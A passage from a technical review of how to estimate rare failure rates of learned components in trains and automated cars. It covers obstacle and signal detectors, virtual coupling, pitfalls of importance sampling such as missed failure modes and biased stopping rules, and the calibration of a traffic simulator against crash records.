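The detector has three redundant modules, each with different training and software. Each module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter in each module compares their outputs and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes as soon as the modules disagree, so it fails to react only if all six channels miss the obstacle or a voter fails.

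To estimate how often a neural network misses obstacles, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test with four steps:

1. Divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing.
2. Draw random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every class has appeared, and repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is.
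3. Suppose that the network fails to recognise some further type of obstacle, which makes up a share u of all obstacles. Calculate how many draws it would take for this type to appear almost certainly.
4. Continue drawing up to that number. If no unrecognised type appears, conclude that the classes are complete, with the stated confidence.

The calculation in step 3 is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to complete a set. If the recognised classes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, after making room for the unrecognised type, the average number of draws is

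E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−ux)) × (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × …] dx

Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this test to plain Monte Carlo, which they say needs too many images when the error probability is small. But E can't be smaller than 1/u, the average number of images needed to see the unrecognised type once. To be 95 percent confident that this type's share is below u, the tester needs about 3/u images without a miss, as with plain Monte Carlo. The classes may help engineers see what the network has learned, but they don't remove the need for a large sample. The test also can't reveal a type of obstacle that is missing from the database.

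The study describes this test but reports no results from it. For the risk calculation, Gleirscher and colleagues instead assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, having concluded from published reports that current error rates are at least 2 percent. They also assume that the detector meets an obstacle or degraded input twice every 24 hours. The hazard rate is then

(2/24) × (0.04 × 0.04)³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

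This is about 300 times lower than the tolerable rate. The full calculation uses a Markov model, which represents the detector as a set of states with random transitions between them, and includes sensor and voter faults. These faults have little effect on the result, so a module's failure probability is approximately the product of its two channels' error probabilities.

With the same inputs, one module would have a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The study gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own figures. Two modules would have a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly above the limit. Three modules would meet the limit, at 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, even if each channel missed 10 percent of obstacles. The result therefore depends more on whether the channels fail independently than on how good they are.

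### When every channel finds the same obstacle difficult

Suppose one obstacle in 20 is hard to see, such as a person in dark clothing at dusk. Each channel misses half of these hard obstacles and about 1.6 percent of the others, so it still misses 4 percent overall. The six channels share no hardware, and on any particular obstacle they make their errors independently. The probability that all six miss an obstacle is nevertheless about

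0.05 × 0.5⁶ = 0.00078

because one obstacle in 20 is difficult for all of them. The table compares the resulting hazard rates per hour with those for fully independent channels:

| Number of modules | Fully independent channels | Channels with the same hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

When the modules share hard cases, the three-module detector's hazard rate is 650 times the tolerable rate. Adding the second and third modules reduces the hazard rate only 16-fold, compared with almost 400,000-fold if the modules failed independently.

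Gleirscher and colleagues consider shared causes of failure. They argue that separate hardware prevents common electrical faults, and that fog, snow or a sandstorm can be detected from the camera images and trigger an emergency stop. The remaining risk is that the neural network and the conventional software evaluate images in a similar way. To check for this, they propose finding the pixels essential to each one's decision and using a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent.

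This test could easily mislead. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test may detect dependence simply because both work well. Two channels can also rely on different pixels and still both fail in poor light. A chi-squared test that detects no dependence doesn't prove independence, especially in a small sample.

It would be more direct to show both channels the same obstacles and count how often they miss the same one. In 10,000 images, independent channels would both miss about 16 obstacles and channels with the hard cases described above about 127, so a test of this size would clearly expose such a strong dependence. Confirming the final hazard rate is much harder. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the six channels can all miss the same obstacle at most once in about 830,000 encounters. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 2.5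 million independent encounters without a joint miss.

Radar or lidar could help, because a person who is hard to see in a camera image at dusk may still reflect a laser pulse clearly. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding such sensors to reduce the hazard rate further. Each extra channel can also raise false alarms, which the hazard rate does not include. If every channel raised one false alarm per 100 hours, independently of the others, six channels would brake the train about once every 17 hours.

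Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy can be used as an argument only against random hardware faults, not against errors in a trained network. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a more general standard for autonomous products. Assessments under that standard can include learning errors, but using it doesn't make those errors independent.

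### A learned signal detector in a shunting yard

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) uses a real neural network in the simulation instead of assuming an error rate. The simulated train must cross a small shunting yard without passing a stop signal or causing another dangerous situation. Its steering system follows explicit rules, which the researchers had already verified assuming perfect perception. The learned part is a version of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, trained to recognise railway signals.

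At each step, the simulator chooses a random image that matches the train's location and the state of the signals from videos of the yard. The network processes the image, and the steering system updates the distance the train may travel. The train then moves forward with probability 75 percent; otherwise, something in the yard changes, such as a signal.

Gruteser and colleagues tested two safeguards, a safety shield and certified control. A safety shield is a set of rules that blocks unsafe actions. Theirs ignores detections away from the signal positions on a map, and stops the train if the network finds no signal where the map shows one. Certified control requires the network to supply evidence for each detection, in this case the part of the image that shows the signal. A simpler program then checks this part for expected features, such as the signal's outline, and rejects the detection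 if it can't find them.

They ran 500 simulations of each configuration, including a version of certified control that accepts all stop signals without checking them:

| Safety shield | Certified control | Average distance travelled | Unsafe runs out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6.4 | 0 |
| No | Yes, except stop signals | 6.1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 221.2 | 184 |
| Yes | No | 247.8 | 86 |
| Yes | Yes, except stop signals | 247.0 | 98 |
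| Yes | Yes | 216.8 | 185 |

The two configurations with no unsafe runs are the least useful, because in each run the network falsely reported a stop signal almost immediately and the train halted before it reached any real signal.

With 95 percent confidence, 500 safe runs show only that fewer than one run in 167 is unsafe. If each run represented ten minutes of operation, the 500 runs would cover 83 hours and rule out only hazard rates above 0.036 per hour, which is 360,000 times the freight detector's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Supporting a rate that low would take 30 million hours, or 180 million such runs, without a failure.

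Adding certified control to the safety shield more than doubled the number of unsafe runs, from 86 to 185. The checker removed every false detection but also rejected many correct ones. Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem to signals that change as the train approaches. The network first recognises a signal that permits the train to proceed, which satisfies the shield. The signal then switches to stop, but the checker rejects the new detection and the train runs past the signal. When stop signals bypassed the checker, the number of unsafe runs fell to 98, which is not reliably different from the 86 without certified control.

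The remaining unsafe runs show that the shield can't compensate for every signal the network misses. Two safeguards can therefore be worse than one if the second discards information that the first needs. The freight detector avoids this problem because one channel can't cancel another's warning.

Failures this frequent don't require a rare-event method. If a better network made them rare, this simulator would suit importance sampling, because it draws every image at random and a tester could have it draw misleading images more often. But on a real approach, successive images show the same signal in the same light, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again. Drawing images independently from a video collection would therefore underestimate the probability of long sequences of misses.

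Main-line signals are also harder to detect than those in a shunting yard, where trains move slowly. H and colleagues note that British drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, or from 220 to 440 metres away at 125 miles per hour. They trained a detector on OSDaR23, a public collection of railway images, but it found none of the test signals 400 metres away.

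### Learned driving and virtually coupled trains

No published study appears to have applied a rare-failure search to a learned train-driving policy. This may be partly because the protection system should turn most dangerous driving errors into unplanned stops. Researchers usually compare reinforcement-learned driving policies by energy use, punctuality and compliance with speed limits on a simulated line. Some add a shield during training that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (2023) works toward safe reinforcement learning for urban transit.

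Another way to evaluate a learned model is to compare its choices with a driver's. H and colleagues recorded 25 runs in the train simulator OpenBVE and trained a statistical model to predict the next power or brake setting. While the train was cruising, a version that took account of the driving situation and earlier inputs was right about 90 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 75 percent for a standard method. These percentages don't measure safety, because a model could safely choose a slightly different power setting every tenth time, while one that almost always agreed with the driver could still fail to brake for a critical signal.

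The missing evidence matters more for virtually coupled trains, which have no physical connection but travel close together and coordinate by radio. The following train may be too close to stop if the leading train stopped suddenly, so it relies on the leading train also needing some distance to brake. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Risk Assessment Methodologies of Decision-making for Virtually Coupled Trains*, point out that traditional protection methods can't be applied at such short distances. An error by the controller could lead to a collision that traditional protection would have prevented.

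Researchers already use learning for this task. *Railway Virtual Coupling* (2023), a survey of control methods, describes a deep Q-network trained to prevent collisions between two coupled trains. This neural network estimates the long-term value of each action, and its reward includes penalties tied to a minimum distance between the trains. Such penalties encourage safe behaviour but don't measure how often the trained controller fails. *A learning model predictive control for virtual coupling in railroads* (2025) adds learning to a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead.

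Wu and colleagues review methods for assessing risk while the trains are running. The simplest is time to collision, the distance between the trains divided by the difference in their speeds. Reachable-set methods calculate every position the trains could reach from their current state and check whether any combination would be a collision. Probabilistic methods also allow for errors in the measured positions. The review excludes risks inside the decision-making module, where a fault in a learned controller would be.

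One measure they describe, conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 percent. It is designed to account for rare disasters, but a tester still has to observe them. Suppose a collision counts as a loss of 1, every other outcome counts as 0, and one run in a million ends in a collision. The conditional value at risk for the worst 1 percent is then 0.0001. In 10,000 plain runs, a tester has a 99 percent chance of seeing no collision, and would then estimate the value as zero.

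A rare-failure search should be easier for two coupled trains than for highway traffic. The disturbances could include delayed messages, slippery rails and sudden braking by the leading train, and a run would fail if the gap closed. If the controller has no memory and the disturbances don't depend on earlier ones, the gap and the two speeds describe the state. Using 100 values for each would give a million states, slightly more than the 810,000 in the T-junction problem that dynamic programming could solve directly. A controller that remembers earlier messages would need a larger model, but splitting on the smallest gap so far could still work.

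### A driverless passenger train on an open line

Driverless operation on open main lines is still at the trial stage, while closed metros already use it. Between June and September 2025, the Dutch national railway company and the train manufacturer CAF ran a passenger train automatically between Hengelo and Enschede, among ordinary traffic, with a safety driver but no passengers aboard. It completed 49 automatic runs, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes, at speeds of up to 125 kilometres per hour.

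As in the shunting-yard study, only perception was learned. A neural network trained on 8,835 images detected obstacles in the camera images, and explicit rules determined the train's response. The train should stop for a person on or very near the track and slow down for a person slightly further away.

Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles, apart from problems in the initial phase that required the safety driver to intervene. The obstacle tests took place at 20 kilometres per hour in dry daylight, and at least ten runs used a mannequin in a reflective vest. At 95 percent confidence, ten runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 percent for such mannequins. Even if all 9 hours and 45 minutes had passed without a dangerous failure, the upper limit on the hazard rate would be about 0.3 per hour, three million times the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues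 consider tolerable for freight trains.

In static tests, the camera system used on the moving train reliably detected people at up to 50 metres. According to the braking calculation, the train can stop within that distance at speeds up to about 34 kilometres per hour. On the faster parts of the route, the detector could not have prevented a collision with a person standing on the track, even if it had worked perfectly within that range.

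The network has four categories: people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops. A fallen tree belongs to none of them, so a test limited to those categories would not show how the train responds to a fallen tree. In a separate set of 600 images from the trial, the network also missed some obstacles that do belong to the categories, mainly distant ones and those in crowds or groups of parked vehicles.

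The trial deliberately left out equipment failures and emergencies, and included no night runs or severe weather. Braakman and colleagues list these among the priorities for further work. They also ran preliminary tests of a lidar method that finds obstacles by their shape, without a neural network. It could in principle detect a fallen tree, but they tested it only while the train was standing still.

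## When an estimate misses a whole type of failure

In the hairpin and pendulum examples, a single experiment could easily miss a failure mode even though the estimate was unbiased. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the estimate from such an experiment can also look very precise, and proposes a method that gives an upper limit on the failure probability instead. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the method from normally distributed inputs to a wider class of distributions and adds more experiments.

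### A precise estimate that is ten times too low

Suppose a car can fail in two ways. Mode A has a nominal probability of 10⁻⁶ and mode B has one of 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the total failure probability is 10⁻⁵. A search finds A but not B. The resulting proposal draws A in half of all runs and B with probability 10⁻⁸, and the remaining runs are safe.

In 100,000 runs, about 50,000 end in A, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is therefore 10⁻⁶, with a calculated relative error of 0.3 percent, but the true value is ten times higher.

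B appears in about one of every 1,000 repetitions of this experiment. Its weight is 9 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸ = 900, so a single B raises the estimate to about 0.009. The average over all repetitions is

0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 0.009 ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is correct. But 999 testers out of 1,000 would report a tenth of the true probability, and the last one would report 900 times the true probability and probably suspect a bug.

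Arief and colleagues prove a similar result for disturbances that follow a bell curve. Suppose a car crashes if a sensor error is more than 4 standard deviations to the right or more than 3.6 to the left. The true crash probability is about 0.00019, and left-hand crashes make up five-sixths of it. The search finds only the right-hand crashes, so the tester's proposal is the nominal bell curve shifted 4 standard deviations to the right. This proposal produces a left-hand crash about once in 70 trillion runs, so with 10,000 runs the estimate is about 0.00003, with a calculated relative error of about 2 percent.

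As crashes become rarer, the true variance grows exponentially relative to the square of the crash probability. But the variance the tester calculates from the runs grows slowly, because the runs almost never include the crashes that make the true variance large.

### Replacing the estimate with an upper limit

The proposed remedy, Deep-PrAE (short for deep probabilistic accelerated evaluation), counts every run as a failure unless there is evidence that the run is safe. This requires assuming what Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a run fails, every run with more extreme inputs fails too.

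Suppose the inputs at the pedestrian crossing are the size of a sensor error and the length of a delay in the sensor signal. If a run with an error of 1 metre and a delay of 0.5 seconds is safe, the assumption implies that every run with smaller values of both is safe. A single safe run therefore rules out failures in a whole rectangle of inputs. The method works as follows:

1. Run simulations with any search method, and label each run as safe or failed.
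2. Draw a rectangle from zero to each safe run. No failure can lie inside these rectangles, so the area outside them contains the whole failure set.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe runs from failed ones. Adjust its threshold until the region it labels safe lies entirely inside the rectangles. Its failure region then contains every real failure but has a smoother edge than the rectangles.
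4. Find the most probable point in this failure region. Set aside the part of the region beyond a flat boundary through that point, then find the most probable point in what remains. Repeat until nothing remains. The points found are called dominating points.
5. Build the proposal as an equal mixture of bell curves, one centred on each dominating point.
6. Draw new inputs from this proposal and compute the weighted estimate, counting every draw in the network's failure region as a failure.

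The last step needs no simulator, because the network classifies each draw as safe or failing. The estimate is too high by design, because the network's failure region also includes some safe inputs.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, developed the search in step 4. In common networks, each unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the edge of the failure region consists of flat pieces. The search then becomes a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are whole numbers, and specialised solvers can handle it. The tester could use the rectangles directly instead of the network, but each of the many corners on their jagged edge may need its own bell curve.

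Deep-PrAE can start from a search that missed a failure mode. If the search never visited mode B's region, it found no safe runs there to rule it out, so the region stays in the enlarged failure set.

### What the certificate guarantees

Arief and colleagues call their guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate. The tester chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, for example 10 percent and 5 percent. The chance that the reported upper limit falls below (1 − ε)p is then at most δ, and the number of runs needed grows no faster than a power of log(1/p). If p falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, log(1/p) rises by half, while plain Monte Carlo needs 1,000 times as many runs. The certificate limits how fast the number of runs grows as p shrinks, but it does not give the number needed for a particular test.

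The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The failure set must be monotone, and the inputs must fully determine the outcome, so that chance does not affect whether an input is labelled safe. The nominal distribution must be known and have thin tails, like a bell curve. The solver must find every dominating point, and the enlarged failure set must meet some technical conditions on how it changes as failures become rarer.

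Monotonicity is the hardest of these assumptions to defend for a learned controller. A car might make an emergency stop when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, but react too late when it brakes moderately. A method that assumes monotonicity would then conclude from a safe run with hard braking that moderate braking is also safe, and its upper limit could be too low without any warning.

The certificate also doesn't show how far the limit may lie above the true value. Arief and colleagues derive a separate bound on how often the network wrongly includes safe inputs. One term in that bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of runs in the first stage and d is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving this term takes about 33,000 times as many runs.

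### Results on test problems and a car-following scenario

In a two-input test problem with failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50 percent too low, even though its calculated relative error was mostly below 5 percent. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 percent too low. The cross-entropy method with two bell curves did well because the problem has two dominating points. Deep-PrAE took its first-stage runs from the single-bell-curve search and still gave valid upper limits. Using the rectangles directly gave limits up to 100 times looser.

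A five-input problem, in which failures surround the nominal average, has infinitely many dominating points. The cross-entropy method's estimates for this problem were too low even with 75 bell curves. In a third problem, a ten-step random walk, Deep-PrAE's upper limits were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

The driving experiment tested the Intelligent Driver Model, not a learned controller. A car controlled by the model follows a human-driven vehicle for 60 seconds. The lead driver's throttle changes at random every four seconds, so 15 numbers define a run, and a crash occurs if the gap closes. The experimenters made crashes rarer by letting the following car brake harder.

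Each method had 10,000 runs, and plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes. With braking limited to 2 metres per second squared, Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the rectangles alone. Its bounds were also tighter, and its relative error was about one-third as large.

Splitting and the single-bell-curve method gave stable estimates, but Arief and colleagues consider them too low because they got higher estimates from the cross-entropy method with 64 bell curves and from a version of Deep-PrAE that counts only real failures in the last step. Their view is plausible, but the true crash probability is unknown, so the experiment cannot confirm that the upper limit is valid.

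It is also unclear whether the certificate applies here. As evidence of monotonicity, Arief and colleagues plotted the crash region for pairs of inputs drawn from five of the 15, holding the others constant. They describe the task only as close to monotone. If the lead car brakes hard early, both cars may be driving slowly when it brakes again, so a more extreme early input could prevent a later crash.

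Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. The relative error they give for this test, about 1 percent, is for the upper limit on the crash rate. Even with an error that small, the crash rate itself could be many times lower than the limit.

### What the common checks can miss

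A tester who wants an estimate rather than a limit usually checks the weights for signs of trouble. The most common check is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. In the example with modes A and B, the 50,000 failures all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 50,000, the highest possible value. If a failure of mode B appears, it drops to about 1. The check therefore reveals the problem only in the rare experiment where a failure of mode B has already appeared.

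The effective sample size also depends on which runs the tester includes. Plain Monte Carlo gives every run a weight of 1, so the effective sample size over all N runs is N, even if none of them failed. For a failure probability, the tester should calculate the effective sample size from the failing runs.

Some testers scale the weights to add up to one, then use their entropy to measure how evenly they are spread. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes this as a way to monitor convergence when the proposal changes during sampling. This measure has the same weakness, because 50,000 equal weights have the highest possible entropy.

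The average weight of all runs, safe and failed, should be close to 1. Missing mode B lowers this average by only 0.000009, while random variation in 100,000 runs changes it by about 0.003.

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights and replaces them with smoother values from the fitted curve. This reduces the scatter of the estimate but adds a small bias. The fitted shape parameter, k, measures how slowly the tail falls off. When k is above 0.5, the fitted distribution has infinite variance, and users commonly treat values above about 0.7 as a warning.

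The failures in mode A have equal weights, so there is no tail to fit and the check gives no warning. In the sensor example, the weights of the right-hand crashes cannot exceed 0.0004, so their tail also looks harmless. Applying the check to all runs doesn't help, because the shifted proposal gives ordinary sensor errors very large weights, which would trigger a warning even if left-hand crashes were impossible.

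Repeating the whole search from different starting points can reveal a mode that only some searches find. But if each search has a 5 percent chance of finding B, ten searches still have a 60 percent chance of missing it. The tester should also compare the failures themselves, not only the estimates, because if one pendulum search finds only falls to the left and another finds only falls to the right, their probability estimates will be the same.

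Another check compares the estimate with plain Monte Carlo at an easier threshold, such as passing within one metre of a pedestrian instead of hitting them. Suppose mode A produces such near misses with probability 0.001 and collisions with probability 10⁻⁶. Mode B is a software freeze that leads straight to a collision, so its probability is 9 × 10⁻⁶ at either threshold. B accounts for less than 1 percent of events at the easier threshold, where a million plain runs have a relative error of about 3 percent. That error is too large for the comparison to reveal that the estimate omits B, even though B accounts for 90 percent of the collision probability.

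### Adding a share of nominal runs

Defensive importance sampling, which mixes nominal runs into the proposal, also limits the weights. If 10 percent of runs are nominal, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, the chance of seeing B in 100,000 runs rises from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, and seeing B once now raises the estimate to only ten times the true value. But a 95 percent chance of seeing B still takes about 3.3 million runs.

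*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* uses the limit on the weights to derive an upper limit on the failure probability that allows for unseen failures:

upper limit = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the sample, W is the largest possible weight, and 1 − β is the confidence level. The last term remains even when V is zero.

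In the example, with W = 10 and 95 percent confidence, 100,000 runs give an upper limit of about 0.00086. This limit is valid but 86 times the true value. Plain Monte Carlo would produce an average of one failure in 100,000 runs, and one failure gives an upper limit of about 0.00005. For very rare failures, this formula can therefore give a worse limit than plain simulation.

The published tests cover more common failures. In one test, a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, violates its height requirements from about 1.37 percent of starting conditions. With a million runs, the formula gave an upper limit of 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent for plain Monte Carlo.

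### How many runs a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that, in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate requires about e^D runs. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real failures and the proposal. In the example, A makes up 10 percent of real failures and B 90 percent, so

D = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/10⁻⁸) ≈ 16.3

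and e^D is about 12 million. This is correct only as a rough order of magnitude, since 12 million runs would still have just an 11 percent chance of containing a B.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, derive the exact condition for the estimate to approach the true value as failures become rarer. The condition depends on the ratio of each real failure's probability among real failures to its probability under the proposal. The number of runs has to be much larger than this ratio for nearly all real failures. The ratio for B is 0.9/10⁻⁸, or 90 million, and B appears roughly once in that many runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives a lower number because it averages the logarithms of the ratios, and A's lower ratio brings down the average.

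Neither result gives the number of runs for a chosen precision. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, do this with a quantity they call integrated coverage. Let C(t) be the share of real failures whose ratio is at least t. The tester finds a value M for which

(1/M) ∫₀^M C(t) dt ≤ ε

and then needs about M/ε runs for a relative error of ε, apart from a constant factor. For the example and an error of 10 percent, M is about 810 million, which means about 8 billion runs. A direct calculation gives the same number, because this precision takes about 81 appearances of B. Plain Monte Carlo would need only 10 million runs. The bound also applies when the variance is infinite, and Block and Shetty prove that no estimator can do substantially better in the worst case.

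All three results require information about the real failures, which the tester may not have. A tester who knows only about mode A would calculate D as ln(1/0.5) and conclude that about two runs are enough.

### When a low variance is too strict a requirement

An estimate can be accurate even when its variance is very large. If the left-hand crashes in the sensor example began at 8 standard deviations instead of 3.6, they would make up only about one in 50 billion crashes, so missing them would barely change the estimate. With the same shifted proposal, 10,000 runs would give an estimate within a few percent of the true value in almost every repetition.

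Yet the variance formula suggests that a 10 percent relative error would take 28 trillion runs, whereas e^D is only about 4. The left-hand crashes have such large weights that they dominate the variance, even though they contribute almost nothing to the crash probability.

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), also by Bai and colleagues, therefore proposes judging a method by how likely its estimate is to be close to the true value. This matters when a problem is too complex for the tester to find every dominating point. The paper warns that this criterion can lead to underestimates, and recommends the stricter variance criteria when the tester can find all the points. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which the variance is infinite but D is finite, so Chatterjee and Diaconis's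 result still applies.

A tester cannot tell the harmless case from the dangerous one from the results alone. 10,000 runs from the shifted proposal will almost certainly produce the same output whether the left-hand crashes begin at 3.6 or 8 standard deviations. Ignoring the variance is safe only if the tester has other reasons to believe the missing failures are improbable, such as knowledge of how the controller works or a separate search of the left-hand region.

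### Stopping when the estimate looks stable

So far, the number of runs has been fixed in advance. Many testers instead stop when the calculated relative error falls below a target, which can bias the estimate. In the example with modes A and B, the relative error reaches 5 percent after about 400 runs. The chance that B has appeared by then is about four in a million.

If the tester always stops after exactly 400 runs, the estimate is unbiased, because a single B adds 900/400 = 2.25 to it. This absurdly high value compensates for all the repetitions in which B is missing. But under the stopping rule, a B makes the relative error jump to nearly 100 percent, so the tester continues. After about 30 billion more runs, the estimate settles near the true value of 10⁻⁵. The average over all repetitions is then

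0.999996 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.000004 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The rule removes the rare overestimates that kept the average correct, so the estimate is too low on average as well as in most experiments.

Stopping rules can also bias an estimate upward. If a tester runs plain Monte Carlo until the first failure and reports one divided by the number of runs, the average estimate is about p ln(1/p), where p is the true failure probability. For p = 10⁻⁵, this is about 11.5 times the true value. The tester can avoid both problems by using a pilot test to choose the number of runs, then drawing a new batch of that size and reporting only its result.

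Discarding experiments that look unstable has much the same effect as stopping early. Some testers combine batches by giving more weight to those with a lower calculated variance. A batch that contains a failure of the rarely sampled type has a huge calculated variance, so it gets almost no weight. Giving batches of equal size equal weight avoids this bias.

### Reusing the runs that trained the proposal

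Changing the proposal between batches, as in the pendulum study, does not by itself bias the estimate. The estimate becomes biased when the tester later recalculates the weights of old runs using a proposal that was fitted to those runs.

Suppose a type of failure has a nominal probability of 10⁻⁵, and the first proposal draws it with probability 0.001. A first batch of 1,000 runs has a 63 percent chance of containing it. If it does, the tester fits a second proposal that draws this failure half the time; otherwise, the second proposal draws it with probability 10⁻⁷. In both cases, the tester then draws another 1,000 runs from the second proposal and weights all 2,000 using the average of the two proposals.

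If the first batch contains the failure, the combined estimate is close to 10⁻⁵. If it does not, the second batch almost certainly does not contain it either, and the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore about 0.63 × 10⁻⁵, or 37 percent too low. Rarely, the failure appears only in the second batch. Its ordinary weight of 100 would then be large enough to correct the average, but the combined formula reduces that weight to 0.02.

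Averaging several proposals is safe when the tester fixes all of them before drawing any runs, as in the multiple importance sampling described earlier. Otherwise, the tester can weight each batch by its own proposal or, like O'Kelly and colleagues, use the early runs only for training. Deep-PrAE also draws new inputs for its last step, which the proof of its certificate requires.

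## Whether simulated traffic and sensor errors match the real ones

As the frozen sensor picture showed, an unbiased estimate is correct only for the traffic and sensor errors the tester assumed. It can still be far from the failure probability on real roads.

Rare failures are especially sensitive to these assumptions because they depend on the tails of the distributions. Suppose a car crashes only if its sensor misplaces a pedestrian by more than 5 metres in one direction. The tester assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The table shows the true crash probability if the real errors are slightly different:

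| Real sensor errors | Crash probability | Compared with the tester's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Standard deviation of 0.9 metres | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 21 times lower |
| Standard deviation of 1.1 metres | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 times higher |
| One error in 1,000 comes from a bell curve three times as wide | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 170 times higher |

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 200 readings are enough to measure the standard deviation to within 10 percent. The error pattern in the last row is much harder to rule out, because it raises the overall standard deviation by only 0.4 percent, and 1,000 readings would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no error larger than 5 metres in either direction.

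### A roundabout fitted to its crash records

The Michigan studies compared their steered traffic with plain runs of the same simulator. In 2021, Feng and colleagues used the simulator's crash rate as the benchmark because the simulator was built with recorded driving data. Such comparisons can't show whether the simulator differs from real traffic. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) went further by comparing simulated crashes with records of real ones.

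Yan and colleagues built a simulator, NeuralNDE, that reproduces a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on these recordings. It takes the last five positions of all the vehicles and predicts a probability distribution for their next five. A second network learned to distinguish simulated paths from recorded ones, and the training adjusted the transformer to make the two harder to tell apart.

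On its own, the traffic network produces far too many crashes because the recordings it learns from contain few dangerous moments. Yan and colleagues added a check before each 0.4-second step. If the predicted positions of two vehicles overlap, the simulator lets the crash happen with a set probability and otherwise uses another network to correct the movement and push the vehicles apart.

They chose the acceptance probabilities in two steps. First, they adjusted a single probability, a, until the simulated crash rate matched the recorded one. Then they gave each type of crash, j, its own probability:

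a_j = a × (recorded share of type j) / (simulated share of type j)

For example, if rear-end collisions make up 80 percent of recorded crashes but 50 percent of simulated ones, the simulator accepts them 1.6 times as often as before.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, the crash rate was 1.25 per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. But the calibration forces both matches, so they don't show that the simulator can predict crashes. Calibrating the simulator on the first three years of data and comparing its results with the last two would test this. With 100 crashes in those two years, the test could detect an error of more than about 20 percent in the crash rate.

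Yan and colleagues also report close agreement on three measures that the calibration did not target directly:

- the severity of crashes, based on the change in speed at impact
- the distance between vehicles when it is below 10 metres
- the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it

The comparisons of post-encroachment time and distance are meant to describe near misses, which the calibration could easily distort. If the traffic network predicts 100 times too many crashes, the simulator has to turn 99 of every 100 predicted crashes into near misses. The agreement on post-encroachment time is therefore encouraging. The distance comparison is weaker evidence, because cars side by side in a two-lane roundabout are already less than 10 metres apart, so the sample must include a lot of ordinary driving.

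For a second roundabout, in Germany, Yan and colleagues compared only normal driving. They also simulated a small road network, but the reference data for it came from another traffic simulator.

Even a simulation that perfectly matched the Ann Arbor roundabout would reproduce crashes between human drivers, and Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently near an automated vehicle. The calibration also applies only to the last 0.4 seconds before a crash, when a tested car has almost no time to respond. A car that brakes earlier or later than a person does would get into different conflicts, and the crash records don't show how often those occur.

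### Replacing a camera with a model of its mistakes

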